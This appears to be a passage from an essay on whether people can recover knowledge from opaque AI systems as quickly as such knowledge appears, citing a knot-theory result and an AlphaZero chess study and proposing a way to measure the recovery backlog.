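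Lackenby and Juhász combined the three into a new quantity and proposed a formula that linked it to the signature. The formula had exceptions, so they corrected it and proved the new version. Mathematicians can now teach the theorem without mentioning the network. This result went much further than the chess study, which ended with people who could find better moves but couldn't state a rule. Finding the theorem also required two experts who could work out how to combine the three measurements.

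### Whether recovery can keep pace

These successes show that people can recover some opaque knowledge, but not that they can do it as fast as new opaque knowledge appears. A researcher who spends three hours on each prompt would need 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, to examine 1,000 prompts, and the company might have replaced the model by then.

To measure the pace, researchers would need to list each year the tasks on which an opaque system had begun to outperform specialists, such as reading a certain kind of scan or predicting which small firms will default. They would also record every method anyone had extracted from such a system and test it on people. One group of specialists would learn the method, while another spent the same time studying examples chosen at random. A task would count as recovered only if the first group did better on new cases without the machine,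 and still did better six months later. Its members would also have to succeed in teaching the method to people who had never seen the machine's output, to show that they hadn't just picked up a knack they couldn't explain.

If 100 tasks joined the list each year and researchers recovered 20, the backlog would grow by 80 a year, however impressive the 20 were. To keep pace, researchers would have to recover at least as many tasks each year, including old ones, as were added. It would be reasonable to leave out tasks where nobody needs an explanation, such as inventing pizza recipes, and to count separately those where a wrong answer could deny someone a loan or a correct diagnosis.

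Nobody keeps such a list. Chess would be an easy place to start, because the program's moves are easy to score and strong players are used to studying puzzles. The researchers could repeat the AlphaZero study with 40 ordinary grandmasters instead of four champions, give half of them random positions, and ask the other half to teach a club player what they had learned.
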